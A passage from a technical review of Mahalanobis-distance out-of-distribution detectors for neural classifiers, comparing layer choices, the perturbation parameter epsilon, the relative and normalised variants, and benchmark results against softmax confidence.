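The detector was almost perfect on noise but did little better than guessing on photographs from new classes, the outliers that differ only in content. At 95% TPR it rejected 5.1% of these photographs, compared with 5% for guessing. At the same threshold it rejected only 2.4% of quick drawings of new classes, despite an AUROC of 66.1%. The drawings' scores were often lower than those of familiar photographs, but few were as low as the lowest 5% of familiar scores.

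Hsu and colleagues tried neither an outlier-tuned version nor the bare score on DomainNet, so these results do not show that outlier tuning would have helped. The single-layer score also does badly on large photographs in other experiments, so the distance itself may be the main problem.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, studied more gradual changes, in which the classes stay the same. One network classified gender from faces of 26-year-olds and then received younger faces. Another classified the sentiment of book reviews from 2005 and then received later ones. A third classified gender from hand X-rays, which Park and colleagues made darker or brighter. They compared the penultimate layer with an equally weighted sum of all layers:

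| Shifted data | Penultimate layer, AUROC (%) | All layers, equal weights, AUROC (%) | Softmax confidence, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces aged 3–4 | 56.4 | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Faces aged 1 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 80.7 |
| Reviews from 2014 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 38.9 |
| X-rays at 40% brightness | 79.5 | 77.8 | 55.7 |
| X-rays at 140% brightness | 69.0 | 79.3 | 54.7 |
| X-rays at double brightness | 85.8 | 96.6 | 62.5 |

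The earlier layers helped with faces and brighter X-rays, made no difference to reviews, and did not help with darker X-rays. Even with them, the Mahalanobis score was no better than softmax confidence on faces. Park and colleagues explain that the features of young faces lie between the two classes, where confidence is low but the distance to a class mean is ordinary. The features of later reviews move away from both classes, so the distance grows while the network becomes more confident. No choice of layer weights can correct for this in general, because a user does not know in advance which way the features will move.

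### How the best ε depends on the data

*No True State-of-the-Art?* tested the rule's other premise, that one ε can suit a network whatever the outliers are. It tried the eleven values from the 2018 paper with the penultimate layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The best value was 0 when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images or celebrity faces, 0.0024 when they were from TinyImageNet or LSUN, and 0.01 when they were from SVHN. These results partly conflict with those in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, where the best value was 0 for TinyImageNet and LSUN too.

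The best ε also depended on the amount of training data. With only 10% of the training images, it was larger for ten of the paper's 16 pairs of familiar and outlier datasets and unchanged for the other six. Zero was best for four pairs with the full training data and for none with the reduced data. The paper concludes that there is "no principled way" to choose ε without outliers.

For the penultimate layer, setting ε to zero lowers AUROC only slightly. The best ε raised AUROC by an average of 2.2 points over the 16 pairs with full training data. The largest gain was 6.2 points, from 88.1% to 94.3%, for the network trained on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as outliers. The paper picked the best ε by its test results, so no other method of choosing from the same list could gain much more. The loss can be larger at a fixed threshold, as the effect of perturbation on TNR in the 2018 ablation shows.

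A detector that uses only in-distribution images also needs enough of them. With ε at zero, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax confidence on 14 pairs with the full training data but on only seven with 10% of it. *No True State-of-the-Art?* attributes the decline to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. By contrast, when Hsu and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set, the Mahalanobis detector needed less data than the five others they tested. Averaging over eight outlier datasets, which included random noise and resized or cropped images, may have hidden the problem. They also used all the layers, and the early ones have fewer features and therefore smaller covariance matrices.

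### Simpler scores on current benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* reports results for both the single-layer detector and the layer ensemble on four training datasets. The ensemble was tuned with validation outliers, not with in-distribution images alone. The table gives AUROC, in percent, on outliers that resemble the training data and on more distant ones. The relative Mahalanobis score, a variant proposed by Ren and colleagues in 2021, subtracts the squared distance to a single mean for all the training data from the squared distance to the nearest class mean.

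| Training set | Single layer: similar / distant | Layer ensemble: similar / distant | Relative score: similar / distant | Softmax confidence: similar / distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 89.7 | 60.4 / 73.9 | 89.8 / 92.2 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 54.3 / 69.3 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| ImageNet | 55.4 / 74.3 | 49.7 / 67.5 | 77.0 / 86.4 | 76.0 / 85.2 |

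The single layer does better than the ensemble but never beats softmax confidence. The relative score has no ε or layer weights to fit, yet it improves on the single-layer score by 2.5 to 21.6 points and beats softmax confidence in five of eight cases. Neither 2018 addition could be expected to improve detection of similar outliers this much without a good sample of them. Subtracting the general distance removes variation that makes an image unusual for the whole dataset without making it less typical of its nearest class than of the others.

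*Mahalanobis++* also changes the distance instead of adding settings. Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before they compute the class means, the covariance and the score:

$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Scaling features to unit length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). Differences in length, which the Gaussian model describes poorly in several newer networks, therefore no longer affect the score. The method needs neither ε nor α, and Müller and Hein report consistent gains over the ordinary distance. Its limitation is that an outlier gets the same score as a familiar image if their features point in the same direction, even when the outlier's features are unusually long or short.

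### Making outliers from the training classes

Some detectors have settings that a user cannot drop. For these, Mondal and colleagues tune on the training data by holding out some classes. If a classifier is trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, for example, images from the other 20 can stand in for outliers. The user tunes the detector to separate these images from images of the 80 training classes, then applies the settings to a classifier trained on all 100. This requires extra training but no outside data.

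Held-out classes are a more natural stand-in than adversarial samples, since they have unfamiliar content and no artificial noise pattern. But they come from the same source as the familiar images, so they share the same resolution, cameras and preparation. A detector tuned on them can learn how the network represents unfamiliar objects, but not how it represents images from a different scanner or photographs of house numbers. Tuning the 2018 detector on them would probably give more weight to late layers, which respond to content, than to early layers, which detect changes in style.

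Lee and Kang tested tuning on held-out classes with their own detectors and found it inadequate on CIFAR-100.
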